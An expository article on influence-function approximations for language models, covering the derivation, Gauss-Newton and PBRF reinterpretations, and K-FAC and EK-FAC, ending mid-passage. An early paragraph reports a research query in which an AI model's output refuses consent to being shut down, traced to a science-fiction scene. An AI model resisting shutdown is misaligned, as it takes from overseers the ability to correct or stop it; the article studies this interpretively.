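# Influence function approximations for large language models and their dependence on architecture

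## What does an influence function compute, and why is it hard for a language model?

An influence function estimates how a trained model's output would change if one training example had counted slightly more or less. Frank Hampel introduced the idea in robust statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it into deep learning in 2017. Researchers now apply it to language models, neural networks that learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, to trace an output back to the training documents that influenced it. The exact calculation needs the inverse of a matrix with one row and one column for every weight in the network, which is far too large to store for a language model. Usable methods therefore approximate the calculation. One important family bases its approximation on the network's layers, so the accuracy of its scores depends partly on how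 well the approximation suits those layers.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. In one query (a model output whose origin one wants to find), an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For the largest model, the top-ranked training passage was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. For a model with 810 million weights, the top passages, including one about Anglican bishops in colonial America, shared little with the query beyond words such as "continue" and "existing".

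### From one example's weighting to a score

Stack all the network's weights into one long vector $\theta$. The loss $L(z,\theta)$ measures how badly the model predicts example $z$. For a language model, $z$ is a stretch of text, and the loss adds up, token by token, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With $N$ examples, training looks for the weights $\theta^\star$ that minimise the average loss

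$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(z_i,\theta).$$

The literal way to measure what example $z_m$ contributed is to delete it, train again and compare the two models. This is leave-one-out retraining, and it costs a full training run per example. An influence function swaps the deletion for a tiny change in how much the example counts. Give $z_m$ an extra weighting $\epsilon$, and let the best weights depend on it:

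$$\theta^\star(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\; J(\theta)+\epsilon\,L(z_m,\theta).$$

At $\epsilon=0$ this is the original model, and $\epsilon=-1/N$ deletes the example. What matters is how fast $\theta^\star$ moves as $\epsilon$ leaves zero.

An influence function uses two objects from calculus, the gradient and the Hessian. The gradient $\nabla L$ is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. The Hessian $H$ is a square table of second derivatives of the average loss. Its entry in row $i$, column $j$ is the rate at which the slope for weight $i$ changes as weight $j$ increases, so the table describes how the average loss curves around $\theta^\star$.

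At a minimum every slope is zero, which gives

$$\nabla J(\theta^\star(\epsilon))+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star(\epsilon))=0.$$

This holds for every small $\epsilon$, so the derivative of the left side with respect to $\epsilon$ is zero as well. At $\epsilon=0$ that derivative is

$$H\,\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon}+\nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star)=0,\qquad\text{hence}\qquad \frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star).$$

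Few people care about the weights themselves. Let $f(\theta)$ be the quantity of interest, for instance the log-probability of the query's completion given its prompt. The chain rule then yields the influence of $z_m$ on $f$:

$$\mathcal I_f(z_m)=-\nabla f(\theta^\star)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star).$$

The influence score has three factors: the query gradient, the inverse curvature and the training gradient. Multiplying the score by $-1/N$ estimates the effect of deleting the training example. Signs vary between papers. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) take the same steps in *Under the Influence* but drop the minus sign because they report the effect of removing an example.

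A simple example is fitting a single weight $\theta$ to ten numbers with the loss $(\theta-x)^2/2$. The best $\theta$ is their mean, say 5, and the curvature is 1. For the data point $x=14$, the gradient is $-9$, so the formula predicts that deleting the point will shift $\theta$ by $-9/10=-0.9$. The mean of the other nine numbers is 4, so the actual shift is $-1$. The error comes from treating a whole deletion as an infinitesimal step, and it shrinks as the dataset grows.

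The inverse Hessian accounts for how sharply the loss curves in each direction in weight space. Where the loss curves steeply, an added training example barely moves the weights, because a larger change would quickly raise the loss on the other examples. A gradient of the same size moves the weights much further in a direction where the loss is nearly flat. Without the inverse Hessian, the influence function reduces to a dot product of two gradients, which treats the curvature as equal in all directions.

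### The size of the matrix

Storing a Hessian takes space that grows with the square of the number of weights, and the work of inverting it grows with the cube. A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with $(7\times10^9)^2 \approx 4.9\times10^{19}$ entries, which take up roughly 196 exabytes at four bytes each. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) puts the dense Hessian of a vision model with 22 million weights at about 1.9 petabytes. In that paper, a dense calculation was feasible for a network of 4,611 weights.

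Multiplying a vector by the Hessian is much easier than storing the Hessian. One can approximate the product $Hv$ by computing the gradient twice, with the weights shifted slightly in each direction along $v$, and dividing the difference by the distance between the two points. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) applies this two-pass method to language models with up to 100 billion weights. But the influence formula requires the inverse-Hessian-vector product $H^{-1}v$, which has no comparable two-pass shortcut.

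### Broken assumptions and their repairs

Even with unlimited storage, there would be a problem because the derivation makes assumptions that are false for neural networks. It assumes that training has reached a minimum, that there is only one minimum, and that the Hessian is positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upward in every direction.

The Hessian is symmetric, so it has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors, and each one's eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in that direction. A network with more weights than its data can determine has directions along which the loss does not change. The eigenvalues for those directions are zero, so the Hessian has no inverse. Engineers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save money or to avoid overfitting. The slopes are then not zero, and some eigenvalues may be negative, which means the loss curves downward in those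 directions. The formula is derived for a minimum, where the loss curves upward, so it gives that part of the influence the wrong sign.

The usual first repair replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix. Write $y_i$ for the network's raw outputs on example $i$, $\mathbf J_i$ for the table of their slopes with respect to the weights (the Jacobian), and $H_{y,i}$ for the Hessian of the loss with respect to those outputs alone. The chain rule splits the full Hessian into two parts, $H=G+R$, with

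$$G=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf J_i^\top H_{y,i}\,\mathbf J_i .$$

The remainder $R$ multiplies the curvature of the network's outputs, as functions of its parameters, by the gradient of the loss with respect to those outputs. The Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ is the Hessian without $R$. It has no negative eigenvalues because cross-entropy, the standard language-model loss, is convex in the outputs.

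*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) lists conditions under which dropping $R$ has a negligible effect. One is that the model predicts every training example almost perfectly, because the output gradients are then close to zero. Another is that the network is so wide that it behaves almost linearly in its weights. The first condition describes pretraining poorly, because the next token is often uncertain however good the model is. In the paper's experiments with small digit classifiers, $R$'s share of the Hessian fell as training went on and rose with depth.

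$G$ has a second identity that makes it practical to estimate. For a network that ends in a softmax (the function that turns raw outputs into probabilities) and trains on cross-entropy, it equals the Fisher information matrix,

$$F=\mathbb E\big[\nabla\log p(\hat y\mid x)\;\nabla\log p(\hat y\mid x)^\top\big],$$

where the label $\hat y$ is a random draw from the model's own predictions. One feeds real text through the model, samples a token from its prediction at each position, and backpropagates as if the samples were the correct answers. Grosse and colleagues call the results pseudo-gradients. The real text stays in place as the input even though the sampled labels do not match it. Using the true next tokens as labels gives a different matrix, the empirical Fisher, which according to Sindlinger and colleagues tracks the Hessian only loosely near the optimum.

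Scaling the loss is another source of error, because the identity requires a loss summed over the tokens of a sequence, while training code often averages. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* that loss functions in software combine the loss with its averaging factor, which makes it easy to lose a constant factor when moving between the mathematics and the code.

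A lost constant would merely rescale every score if it were not for the other repair. $G$ can still have zero eigenvalues, so practitioners add a small positive number $\lambda$, the damping, to all of them. The matrix becomes $G+\lambda I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and the working formula is

$$\mathcal I_f(z_m)=-\nabla f(\theta^s)^\top (G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta^s),$$

with $\theta^s$ standing for the weights at which training happened to stop. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\sigma$, the inverse multiplies by $1/(\sigma+\lambda)$. Directions much stiffer than $\lambda$ hardly notice, while flat ones get a multiplier near $1/\lambda$ instead of an infinite one. If $\lambda$ exceeds every eigenvalue by a wide margin, the score collapses to the plain gradient dot product. Damping is therefore a choice about how much curvature information to keep, and a misplaced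 constant in $G$ quietly changes that choice.

### What the repaired formula estimates

After so many substitutions it is fair to ask whether the formula still has anything to do with leave-one-out retraining. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argued that it answers a different question, and they wrote that question down. They call it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF):

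$$\theta^s(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_i\big(y_i(\theta),y_i(\theta^s)\big)+\epsilon\,L(z_m,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2 .$$

The first term replaces the training loss. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, the gap between the loss at the new outputs and the straight-line extrapolation of the loss from the old ones:

$$D_i(y,y^s)=L_i(y)-L_i(y^s)-\nabla L_i(y^s)^\top(y-y^s).$$

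It is never negative, and it is zero when the outputs have not changed. With cross-entropy, minimising it amounts to training on the model's own earlier predictions instead of the original labels. The last term penalises distance from the current weights, with strength equal to the damping $\lambda$.

This construction removes the broken assumptions. As the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, the divergence and the distance penalty both vanish at $\theta^s$, so $\theta^s$ minimises the objective at $\epsilon=0$ whether or not training had converged. The output gradient of $D_i$ is also zero there, so the remainder $R$ drops out and the objective's Hessian is exactly $G+\lambda I$. The rest of the derivation is unchanged and gives the damped formula. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes that formula as the exact influence for a different object. This is right for an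 infinitesimal $\epsilon$, but using the formula to estimate the effect of a full deletion still produces the error seen in the toy case.

Put in words, the PBRF describes a finished model that shifts just enough to fit one example slightly better or worse, while holding its predictions on the rest of the data, and its weights, close to where they are. Leave-one-out retraining describes a model that never saw the example. Bae and colleagues split the distance between the influence estimate and retraining into five parts:

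- the warm-start gap, between retraining from random weights and continuing from the trained ones;
- the proximity gap, which damping introduces;
- the non-convergence gap, because continued training improves an unfinished model whatever one deletes;
- linearisation error, from the infinitesimal step;
- solver error, from computing the inverse-Hessian-vector product only roughly.

The first three dominated on every task the team tried. The last two were at least ten times smaller for most of the neural networks. To test the effect on predictions, the team deleted randomly chosen training images of handwritten digits and compared the estimated change in test loss with the change under each procedure. The correlations with the influence estimate were as follows.

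| Network | Retraining from scratch (Pearson) | Retraining from trained weights (Pearson) | PBRF (Pearson) | PBRF (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The contrast is large, but each setting involved only 20 deletions, and LeNet's rank correlation of 0.52 shows that a few large effects can produce a high Pearson correlation. The only language model in the study was a two-layer transformer trained on the Penn Treebank, a small text corpus. For that model, the non-convergence gap was the largest of the five.

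Bae and colleagues think the PBRF is worth knowing even for someone who set out to learn about retraining. They regard the effect of extra training as a nuisance unrelated to the deleted example, and they show that the PBRF still picks out mislabelled data. Grosse and colleagues accept the reinterpretation but expect estimates tied to the final weights to miss events during training, such as the formation of complex circuits or a wholesale reorganisation of the model's representations. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) found a related limit. The original and perturbed training runs drift apart, so an influence estimate loses predictive power over training time even when training involves no randomness. They could still correct wrong predictions with a few fine-tuning steps on influential examples, the sort of local change the PBRF describes.

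Retraining is also an imperfect standard. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, point out that two runs on identical data give different models, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Retraining without example $z_m$ can therefore produce a distribution of models rather than a single one. The paper also shows, without assuming a convex loss, that influence functions emerge as a limit of unrolled differentiation, a more compute-intensive method that differentiates through the entire training run. This gives the formula a second justification, independent of the PBRF.

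A high influence score supports the claim that a small adjustment to the finished model based on that training example would change its answer. It is much weaker evidence that the model would have answered differently if it had never seen the example.

### Three ways to check a score

Researchers test influence scores against three yardsticks, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

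Correlation with the PBRF is the easiest test to pass. It requires minimising the PBRF objective directly for a handful of training examples, recording how the query changes, and correlating those changes with the influence scores. This checks the approximate curvature matrix and the arithmetic, but it cannot detect a mismatch between the PBRF and retraining because it doesn't use a retrained model.

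Leave-one-out retraining is the most literal way to measure a document's influence. But deleting one document from a large corpus usually changes the model less than a new random seed does, so one has to average over many runs. Leave-one-out retraining can also miss the combined effect of a group of documents. If a hundred documents state the same fact, deleting any one of them may change almost nothing.

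The linear datamodeling score (LDS) deals with both problems by removing many examples at once. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, defined it as follows. Draw $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training data, each containing the same fraction $\alpha$ of it. Train a model on each subset and record its output on the query. Predict that output by adding up the attribution scores $\tau_i$ of the examples in the subset. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the two lists,

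$$\mathrm{LDS}=\rho\Big(\{f(\theta^\star(S_j))\}_{j=1}^m,\;\Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i\Big\}_{j=1}^m\Big),$$

averaged over queries. A score of 1 means that the method ranks the retrained models perfectly, and 0 means no relation. Because only ranks count, a method can misjudge the size of every effect and still do well.

Park and colleagues estimate the LDS with 100 to 500 models. Averaging out random seeds requires more models. Hong and colleagues retrained a classifier with 1,617 training images 5,000 times per setting, using 100 subsets with 50 seeds each. Each subset left out half the data, whereas the derivation assumes an infinitesimal change, and Bae and colleagues had found that linearisation error rises sharply as the share of deleted examples grows. The LDS is thus a severe test for an influence function, but it is closer than the PBRF to what most users want to know.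 Nobody can afford thousands of pretraining runs at the scale of a commercial language model, so measured accuracy comes mostly from smaller models.

### Solvers, and the layers they ignore

The older way to get the inverse-Hessian-vector product is to approach it step by step. The algorithm LiSSA starts from $r_0=v$ and repeats

$$r_j=v+\big(I-\alpha(\tilde G+\lambda I)\big)\,r_{j-1},$$

where $\tilde G$ is an estimate of $G$ from a small batch of data and $\alpha$ (here a step size) is small enough to keep the sequence from blowing up. After many steps, $\alpha r_j$ settles near $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}v$. Each step costs at least as much as a gradient, and accurate results often take thousands of steps. The usual order of work is to set $v$ to the query gradient, solve once, and take the dot product of the result with every training gradient, which avoids a separate solve for each training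 example. But the solver returns the inverse applied to that one vector and never the inverse itself, so a new query means starting again from scratch. Stopping early has a side effect too: as Bae and colleagues note, a truncated run of LiSSA implicitly adds damping beyond the $\lambda$ that the user chose.

LiSSA can be applied without knowing the network's architecture. Structured approximations are less general because they assume a simple form for the curvature of each layer, so they depend on which kinds of layers the language model has. They fit this form once and reuse it for every query.

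Nearly all current language models are transformers. An embedding table first turns each token into a vector, and the vectors then pass through a stack of layers with the same design. Each layer has two main components, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention lets each position use information from earlier ones. Its four weight matrices are the query, key, value and output projections (this "query" is unrelated to the query of an influence function). The MLP then processes each position separately, with one matrix that expands the vector, a nonlinear function, and a second matrix that shrinks it back. Normalisation steps between these components rescale the vectors with a small number of learned factors. Finally, an output layer computes one raw score per token in the vocabulary, and the softmax turns those scores into probabilities. Most of the weights are therefore in ordinary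 matrices that multiply a vector. James Martens and Roger Grosse designed K-FAC, the approximation that most structured methods build on, for this kind of layer.

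## How do K-FAC and EK-FAC make the curvature matrix invertible?

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces each layer's block of the Gauss-Newton matrix with two much smaller matrices, so only the small matrices need to be inverted. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) proposed the method to train networks faster. *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (George, Laurent and colleagues, 2018) added a correction to K-FAC's eigenvalues, and the corrected version is called EK-FAC. The 2018 paper traces the underlying Kronecker form to a 2000 paper by Tom Heskes.

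### The gradient of a single layer

Suppose a layer multiplies an input vector $a$ of length $M$ by a $P \times M$ weight matrix $W$ to produce the output $s=Wa$. (A bias, a constant added to each output, can be included by appending a 1 to $a$ and a column to $W$.) Suppose also that the network uses this layer once per example, as a simple image classifier does. A transformer applies each matrix to every token, so the gradient for that matrix adds up contributions from all the tokens.

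Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, works backward from the loss. When it reaches this layer it has the output gradient $g=\partial L/\partial s$, a list of $P$ slopes. The weight in row $p$ and column $m$ affects the loss only through the output $s_p$, in proportion to the activation $a_m$, so its slope is $g_p a_m$. The whole table of slopes is therefore an outer product:

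$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}=g\,a^\top .$$

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has about 67 million weights, but 20,480 numbers fix its entire gradient on one example.

To build a curvature matrix, one needs this gradient as a single long vector. Stacking the columns of the table, an operation written $\mathrm{vec}$, gives the Kronecker product of $a$ and $g$. The Kronecker product $A\otimes B$ of two matrices replaces every entry of $A$ with that entry times the whole of $B$:

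$$A\otimes B=\begin{bmatrix}A_{11}B&\cdots&A_{1n}B\\ \vdots&\ddots&\vdots\\ A_{m1}B&\cdots&A_{mn}B\end{bmatrix}.$$

For two short vectors, $(a_1,a_2)\otimes(g_1,g_2)=(a_1g_1,\,a_1g_2,\,a_2g_1,\,a_2g_2)$, which lists the slopes of all four weights.

The Gauss-Newton matrix is the average outer product of a pseudo-gradient with itself. If $\mathbb E$ denotes the average over examples and sampled labels, the block for this layer is

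$$G_\ell=\mathbb E\big[(a\otimes g)(a\otimes g)^\top\big]=\mathbb E\big[aa^\top\otimes gg^\top\big].$$

This expression is still exact, but $G_\ell$ is too large to use in practice. For the layer with 67 million weights, it has $4.5\times10^{15}$ entries, which take up about 18 petabytes at four bytes each.

### Treating different layers as uncorrelated

K-FAC sets to zero every entry of $G$ that pairs weights from two different layers. The resulting matrix is block-diagonal, with one block per layer, so it can be inverted by inverting each block separately.

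Hong and colleagues explain that the discarded entries are large when changing one layer's weights has much the same effect on the network's outputs as changing another's. They cite a proof that these entries become relatively small as the number of output classes grows. The proof covers linear models and networks with one hidden layer, at random initialisation, so it suggests but does not show that the entries are relatively small in language models, which choose among tens of thousands of tokens.

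Martens and Grosse offer a different defence, based on the inverse of $G$. Gradients computed with labels sampled from the model average to zero, so $G$ is their covariance matrix. It is a standard result in statistics that each row of an inverse covariance matrix contains, up to scaling, the coefficients for predicting one variable from all the others. The best predictors of one weight's slope are probably the other slopes in the same layer, followed by those in adjacent layers. The inverse should therefore have its large entries in or next to the diagonal blocks, even if $G$ has large entries everywhere.

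They checked this on a small digit classifier with four hidden layers of 20 units each. The inverse had roughly the predicted pattern, but the matrix itself did not. Dropping the entries between layers gave a rather poor approximation of the matrix but a reasonably good approximation of its inverse. Influence functions use only the inverse, so its accuracy is what matters here, though one tiny network is weak evidence about a model with billions of weights. The paper also develops a version that keeps the connections between neighbouring layers in the inverse, but Grosse and colleagues use the simpler block-diagonal form for language models.

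With separate blocks, the influence score becomes a sum with one term per layer:

$$\mathcal I_f(z_m)\approx-\sum_{\ell}\nabla_\ell f^\top\,(G_\ell+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla_\ell L(z_m),$$

where $\nabla_\ell$ is the part of the gradient that belongs to layer $\ell$. Grosse and colleagues use the terms to locate influence within the network. The exact score has no such clean breakdown, because it also contains terms that join pairs of layers.

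### Treating activations and output gradients as independent

A single block is still far too big. K-FAC shrinks it by averaging the two halves of the Kronecker product separately:

$$\mathbb E\big[aa^\top\otimes gg^\top\big]\;\approx\;\mathbb E\big[aa^\top\big]\otimes\mathbb E\big[gg^\top\big]=A\otimes S .$$

The factor $A$ has $M$ rows and columns and records which inputs tend to be active together. The factor $S$ has $P$ rows and columns and does the same for the output gradients. For any pair of weights, the substitution reads

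$$\mathbb E[a_i a_j\,g_k g_l]\approx\mathbb E[a_i a_j]\;\mathbb E[g_k g_l].$$

So *products* of activations must be uncorrelated with *products* of output gradients. It isn't enough for each activation to be uncorrelated with each gradient.

Martens and Grosse call this a "major approximation" and doubt that it becomes exact under any realistic assumptions. They derive the error for a pair of weights as

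$$\kappa(a_i,a_j,g_k,g_l)+\mathbb E[a_i]\,\kappa(a_j,g_k,g_l)+\mathbb E[a_j]\,\kappa(a_i,g_k,g_l).$$

Here $\kappa$ is a cumulant, a measure of the interaction among several variables beyond their means and pairwise covariances. Cumulants of three or more variables are zero when the variables are jointly Gaussian, so the error is small to the extent that activations and gradients are close to jointly Gaussian. The authors know of no argument that activations and gradients should be. In the digit classifier, the errors over the four middle layers added up to 2,894, against an upper bound of 4,135 computed from the cumulants. The bound is of the right order of magnitude, which supports the explanation of the error but doesn't show that the error is small.

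*Eigenvalue Corrected Noisy Natural Gradient* (2018) cites a proof that the substitution is exact for deep linear networks, which are stacks of weight matrices with no nonlinear functions between them. With a squared loss, for example, a label sampled from the model is the prediction plus random noise, so the gradient at the output is pure noise. Backpropagation multiplies this noise by fixed matrices, so the gradient at every layer is independent of the input. In a real language model, the gradients depend on the input because the slopes of the nonlinear functions vary with it, and so does the size of the gradient at the softmax, which is small when the model is confident.

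According to Hong and colleagues, the factorization into $A$ and $S$ loses the coupling between activations and gradients on individual examples. If a certain kind of input both strongly activates a group of units and makes the model's prediction uncertain, $A$ reflects the activation and $S$ reflects the uncertainty, but neither captures that they occur together.

### Two small inverses in place of a large one

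Two identities make the Kronecker form worth its errors:

$$(A\otimes S)^{-1}=A^{-1}\otimes S^{-1},\qquad (A\otimes S)\,\mathrm{vec}(X)=\mathrm{vec}(S X A^\top).$$

Let $V$ be this layer's part of the query gradient, arranged in the same shape as $W$. Putting the identities together gives the inverse-Hessian-vector product for the layer:

$$G_\ell^{-1}\,\mathrm{vec}(V)\approx\mathrm{vec}\big(S^{-1}\,V\,A^{-1}\big).$$

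K-FAC never has to form the large matrix. Multiplying by $A^{-1}$ shrinks the gradient along input directions that often have large components in the data, and multiplying by $S^{-1}$ shrinks it along output directions to which the loss is sensitive.

Inverting the two factors takes on the order of $M^3+P^3$ operations, compared with $(MP)^3$ for the full block. For the layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, that is about $4.5\times10^{12}$ operations instead of $3\times10^{23}$, ignoring constant factors. During training, an optimiser has to repeat the inversion as the weights change. For influence functions the weights stay fixed, so, as Grosse and colleagues point out, the inverses can be computed once and reused for every query. Each new query then needs only matrix multiplications.

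### Why the labels come from the model

The activations do not depend on the labels, so one can compute $A$ from an ordinary forward pass. The output gradients do depend on the labels, so one must compute $S$ from pseudo-gradients, which use labels sampled from the model. Using the dataset's labels would allow one to reuse gradients from ordinary training, but it would give the empirical Fisher instead of the true Fisher, which is the matrix needed here.

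We can see why in a model with a single raw score $z$ and two possible answers. If the model gives the first answer probability 0.9, the slope of the loss with respect to $z$ is $-0.1$ when the first answer is correct and $0.9$ when the second is. The curvature is $0.9\times0.1=0.09$ in both cases. Dangel and colleagues stress that the curvature of the cross-entropy loss at the outputs does not depend on the label.

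Sampled labels recover that curvature on average. Nine times in ten the squared slope is 0.01, and one time in ten it is 0.81, so the mean is

$$0.9\times0.01+0.1\times0.81=0.09 .$$

The empirical Fisher uses only the true label, so it does not average over the possible answers. If the first answer is correct, the estimate is 0.01, which is nine times too small. If the second is correct, it is 0.81, which is nine times too large. The empirical Fisher therefore underestimates the curvature for examples the model predicts well and overestimates it for examples the model predicts poorly. Multiplying by a single constant cannot correct this, because the error differs between examples.

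Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) explain in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that the empirical Fisher, despite its name, is not a sampling estimate of the Fisher matrix, because its labels come from the training data rather than from the model. The two matrices approach each other when the model's predictions match the true distribution of labels, but they consider the conditions for this unlikely to hold in practice. On a plain linear regression, they found that correcting gradients with the empirical Fisher distorted them and gave worse steps than leaving them uncorrected.

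They also warn that statisticians often use "empirical Fisher" for the matrix with real inputs and sampled labels, which machine-learning papers simply call the Fisher. Programs called K-FAC don't all compute this matrix, because other people have re-implemented the method with true labels. George and colleagues used true labels in all their experiments, although their derivation works with either kind of label.

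Sampling takes little computation. Martens and Grosse found that one additional backward pass, with one sampled label per example, gave a good estimate. Individual samples are noisy, but $S$ averages over many of them.

### A worked example with two data points

Consider a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and a dataset of two examples. In one example the activations are $(2,0)$ and the output gradients are $(1,0)$. In the other the activations are $(0,1)$ and the output gradients are $(0,3)$. The weight gradients are

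$$(2,0)\otimes(1,0)=(2,0,0,0),\qquad(0,1)\otimes(0,3)=(0,0,0,3).$$

Averaging their outer products gives the true block, $\mathrm{diag}(2,0,0,4.5)$, where $\mathrm{diag}$ lists the diagonal of a matrix that is zero elsewhere. K-FAC averages the activations and the gradients separately:

$$A=\mathrm{diag}(2,\,0.5),\qquad S=\mathrm{diag}(0.5,\,4.5),\qquad A\otimes S=\mathrm{diag}(1,\,9,\,0.25,\,2.25).$$

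The last two columns of the table show the multiplier that each version applies to the gradient after damping with $\lambda=0.5$.

| Weight | True curvature | K-FAC curvature | True multiplier | K-FAC multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to output 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Input 1 to output 2 | 0 | 9 | 2.00 | 0.11 |
| Input 2 to output 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| Input 2 to output 2 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

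K-FAC's largest error is on the weight from input 1 to output 2. The average squared value of input 1 is 2, and the average squared gradient at output 2 is 4.5. K-FAC multiplies these to get a curvature of 9, the highest of the four. The true curvature is zero, because input 1 is active only in the example where output 2 has no gradient. K-FAC loses the correlation between which input is active and which output has a gradient. For the same reason, it halves the curvature of the two weights that the data do use. Each of these weights connects an input to an output that has a gradient when the input is active, but K-FAC spreads this joint activity over pairings that never occur.

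K-FAC now treats a flat direction as the one with the highest curvature. If a new document and a query both have gradients on the weight from input 1 to output 2, K-FAC would report a nineteenth of the correct influence through that weight.

### Correcting the eigenvalues

K-FAC makes this mistake because its eigenvalues have too little freedom. Write the eigendecompositions of the two factors as $A=Q_A\Lambda_AQ_A^\top$ and $S=Q_S\Lambda_SQ_S^\top$, where the columns of each $Q$ are eigenvectors and each $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix of eigenvalues. Then

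$$A\otimes S=(Q_A\otimes Q_S)\,(\Lambda_A\otimes\Lambda_S)\,(Q_A\otimes Q_S)^\top .$$

Every eigenvalue of the product is an eigenvalue of $A$ times an eigenvalue of $S$, so in the large layer, the 20,480 eigenvalues of $A$ and $S$ determine all 67 million of the product's. But these form a diagonal matrix with only one entry per weight, which is small enough to store in full.

EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors and measures each eigenvalue afresh. With $\mathcal D\theta_\ell$ for the layer's pseudo-gradient as one long vector, it replaces $\Lambda_A\otimes\Lambda_S$ with a diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ whose entries are

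$$\Lambda_{ii}=\mathbb E\Big[\big((Q_A\otimes Q_S)^\top\mathcal D\theta_\ell\big)_i^2\Big].$$

Each entry is the average squared length of the pseudo-gradient along one eigenvector. (The transpose matters in code. Grosse and colleagues omit it from their printed version of the formula, while George and colleagues include it.)

In the example, $A$ and $S$ are diagonal, so the eigenvectors are the four weight axes. The average squared gradients along them are 2, 0, 0 and 4.5, and EK-FAC recovers the true block exactly.

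George and colleagues prove that, for these eigenvectors, EK-FAC's eigenvalues minimize the approximation error in the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. Rotating a matrix does not change its Frobenius norm, so one can compare the true block with its approximation in the coordinates of the eigenvectors. The approximation is diagonal in those coordinates, so the choice of eigenvalues affects only the error on the diagonal, and the formula for $\Lambda_{ii}$ makes that error zero. K-FAC's eigenvalues are one possible choice, so EK-FAC's error is never larger than K-FAC's.

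The guarantee doesn't extend to the inverse. The EK-FAC paper notes that a closer approximation of $G$ need not give a closer approximation of $G^{-1}v$, since large eigenvalues dominate the Frobenius norm while small ones dominate the inverse. The paper also reports that EK-FAC's eigenvalues tracked the true ones much better than K-FAC's while a small image model trained. But the experiment computed the eigenvectors only once, at the start, so part of K-FAC's error came from being out of date as the weights changed, which doesn't happen with a finished model.

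Nor can new eigenvalues repair wrong eigenvectors. Hong and colleagues describe the correction as rescaling the coordinates without rotating them. A variation on the example shows the difference. Let the activations be $(2,1)$ in one example and $(2,-1)$ in the other, with output gradients equal to the activations. Now $A$ and $S$ are both $\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$, and K-FAC gives $\mathrm{diag}(16,4,4,1)$. The average squared gradients along the four axes are also 16, 4, 4 and 1, so EK-FAC changes nothing. The true block is

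$$\begin{bmatrix}16&0&0&4\\0&4&4&0\\0&4&4&0\\4&0&0&1\end{bmatrix},$$

and its eigenvalues are 17, 8, 0 and 0. Raising the second weight while lowering the third by the same amount costs nothing on this data, yet EK-FAC assigns that direction a curvature of 4. This time the missing correlation is between signs: the product of the two activations is positive exactly when the product of the two output gradients is.

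More computing time does not remove this kind of error. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts EK-FAC with iterative solvers such as LiSSA, which approach the exact answer if run long enough. The paper's method, ASTRA, uses the EK-FAC inverse to guide each step of an iterative solver. With suitable settings, the first step reproduces the EK-FAC answer, and later steps reduce its error.

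### Damping and the full procedure

The influence formula calls for $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}$ and not $G^{-1}$. This is awkward for K-FAC, because $A\otimes S+\lambda I$ is a sum of two Kronecker products, and the rule for inverting a single product no longer applies. Martens and Grosse mostly avoided the difficulty by damping each factor separately:

$$\big(A+\pi\sqrt\lambda\,I\big)\otimes\Big(S+\tfrac{1}{\pi}\sqrt\lambda\,I\Big).$$

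The number $\pi$ (not the circle constant) balances the two factors. A good choice for $\pi^2$ is the average eigenvalue of $A$ divided by that of $S$. Multiplying out the brackets gives $A\otimes S+\lambda I$ plus two unwanted terms, $\pi\sqrt\lambda\,(I\otimes S)$ and $\tfrac1\pi\sqrt\lambda\,(A\otimes I)$. In training, this factored damping often worked better than exact damping, for reasons the authors found "somewhat mysterious". For an influence function, the extra terms are a drawback because they change the curvature matrix we set out to invert.

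Once the eigenvectors are available, exact damping is easy: one adds $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue. The damped product for a layer is

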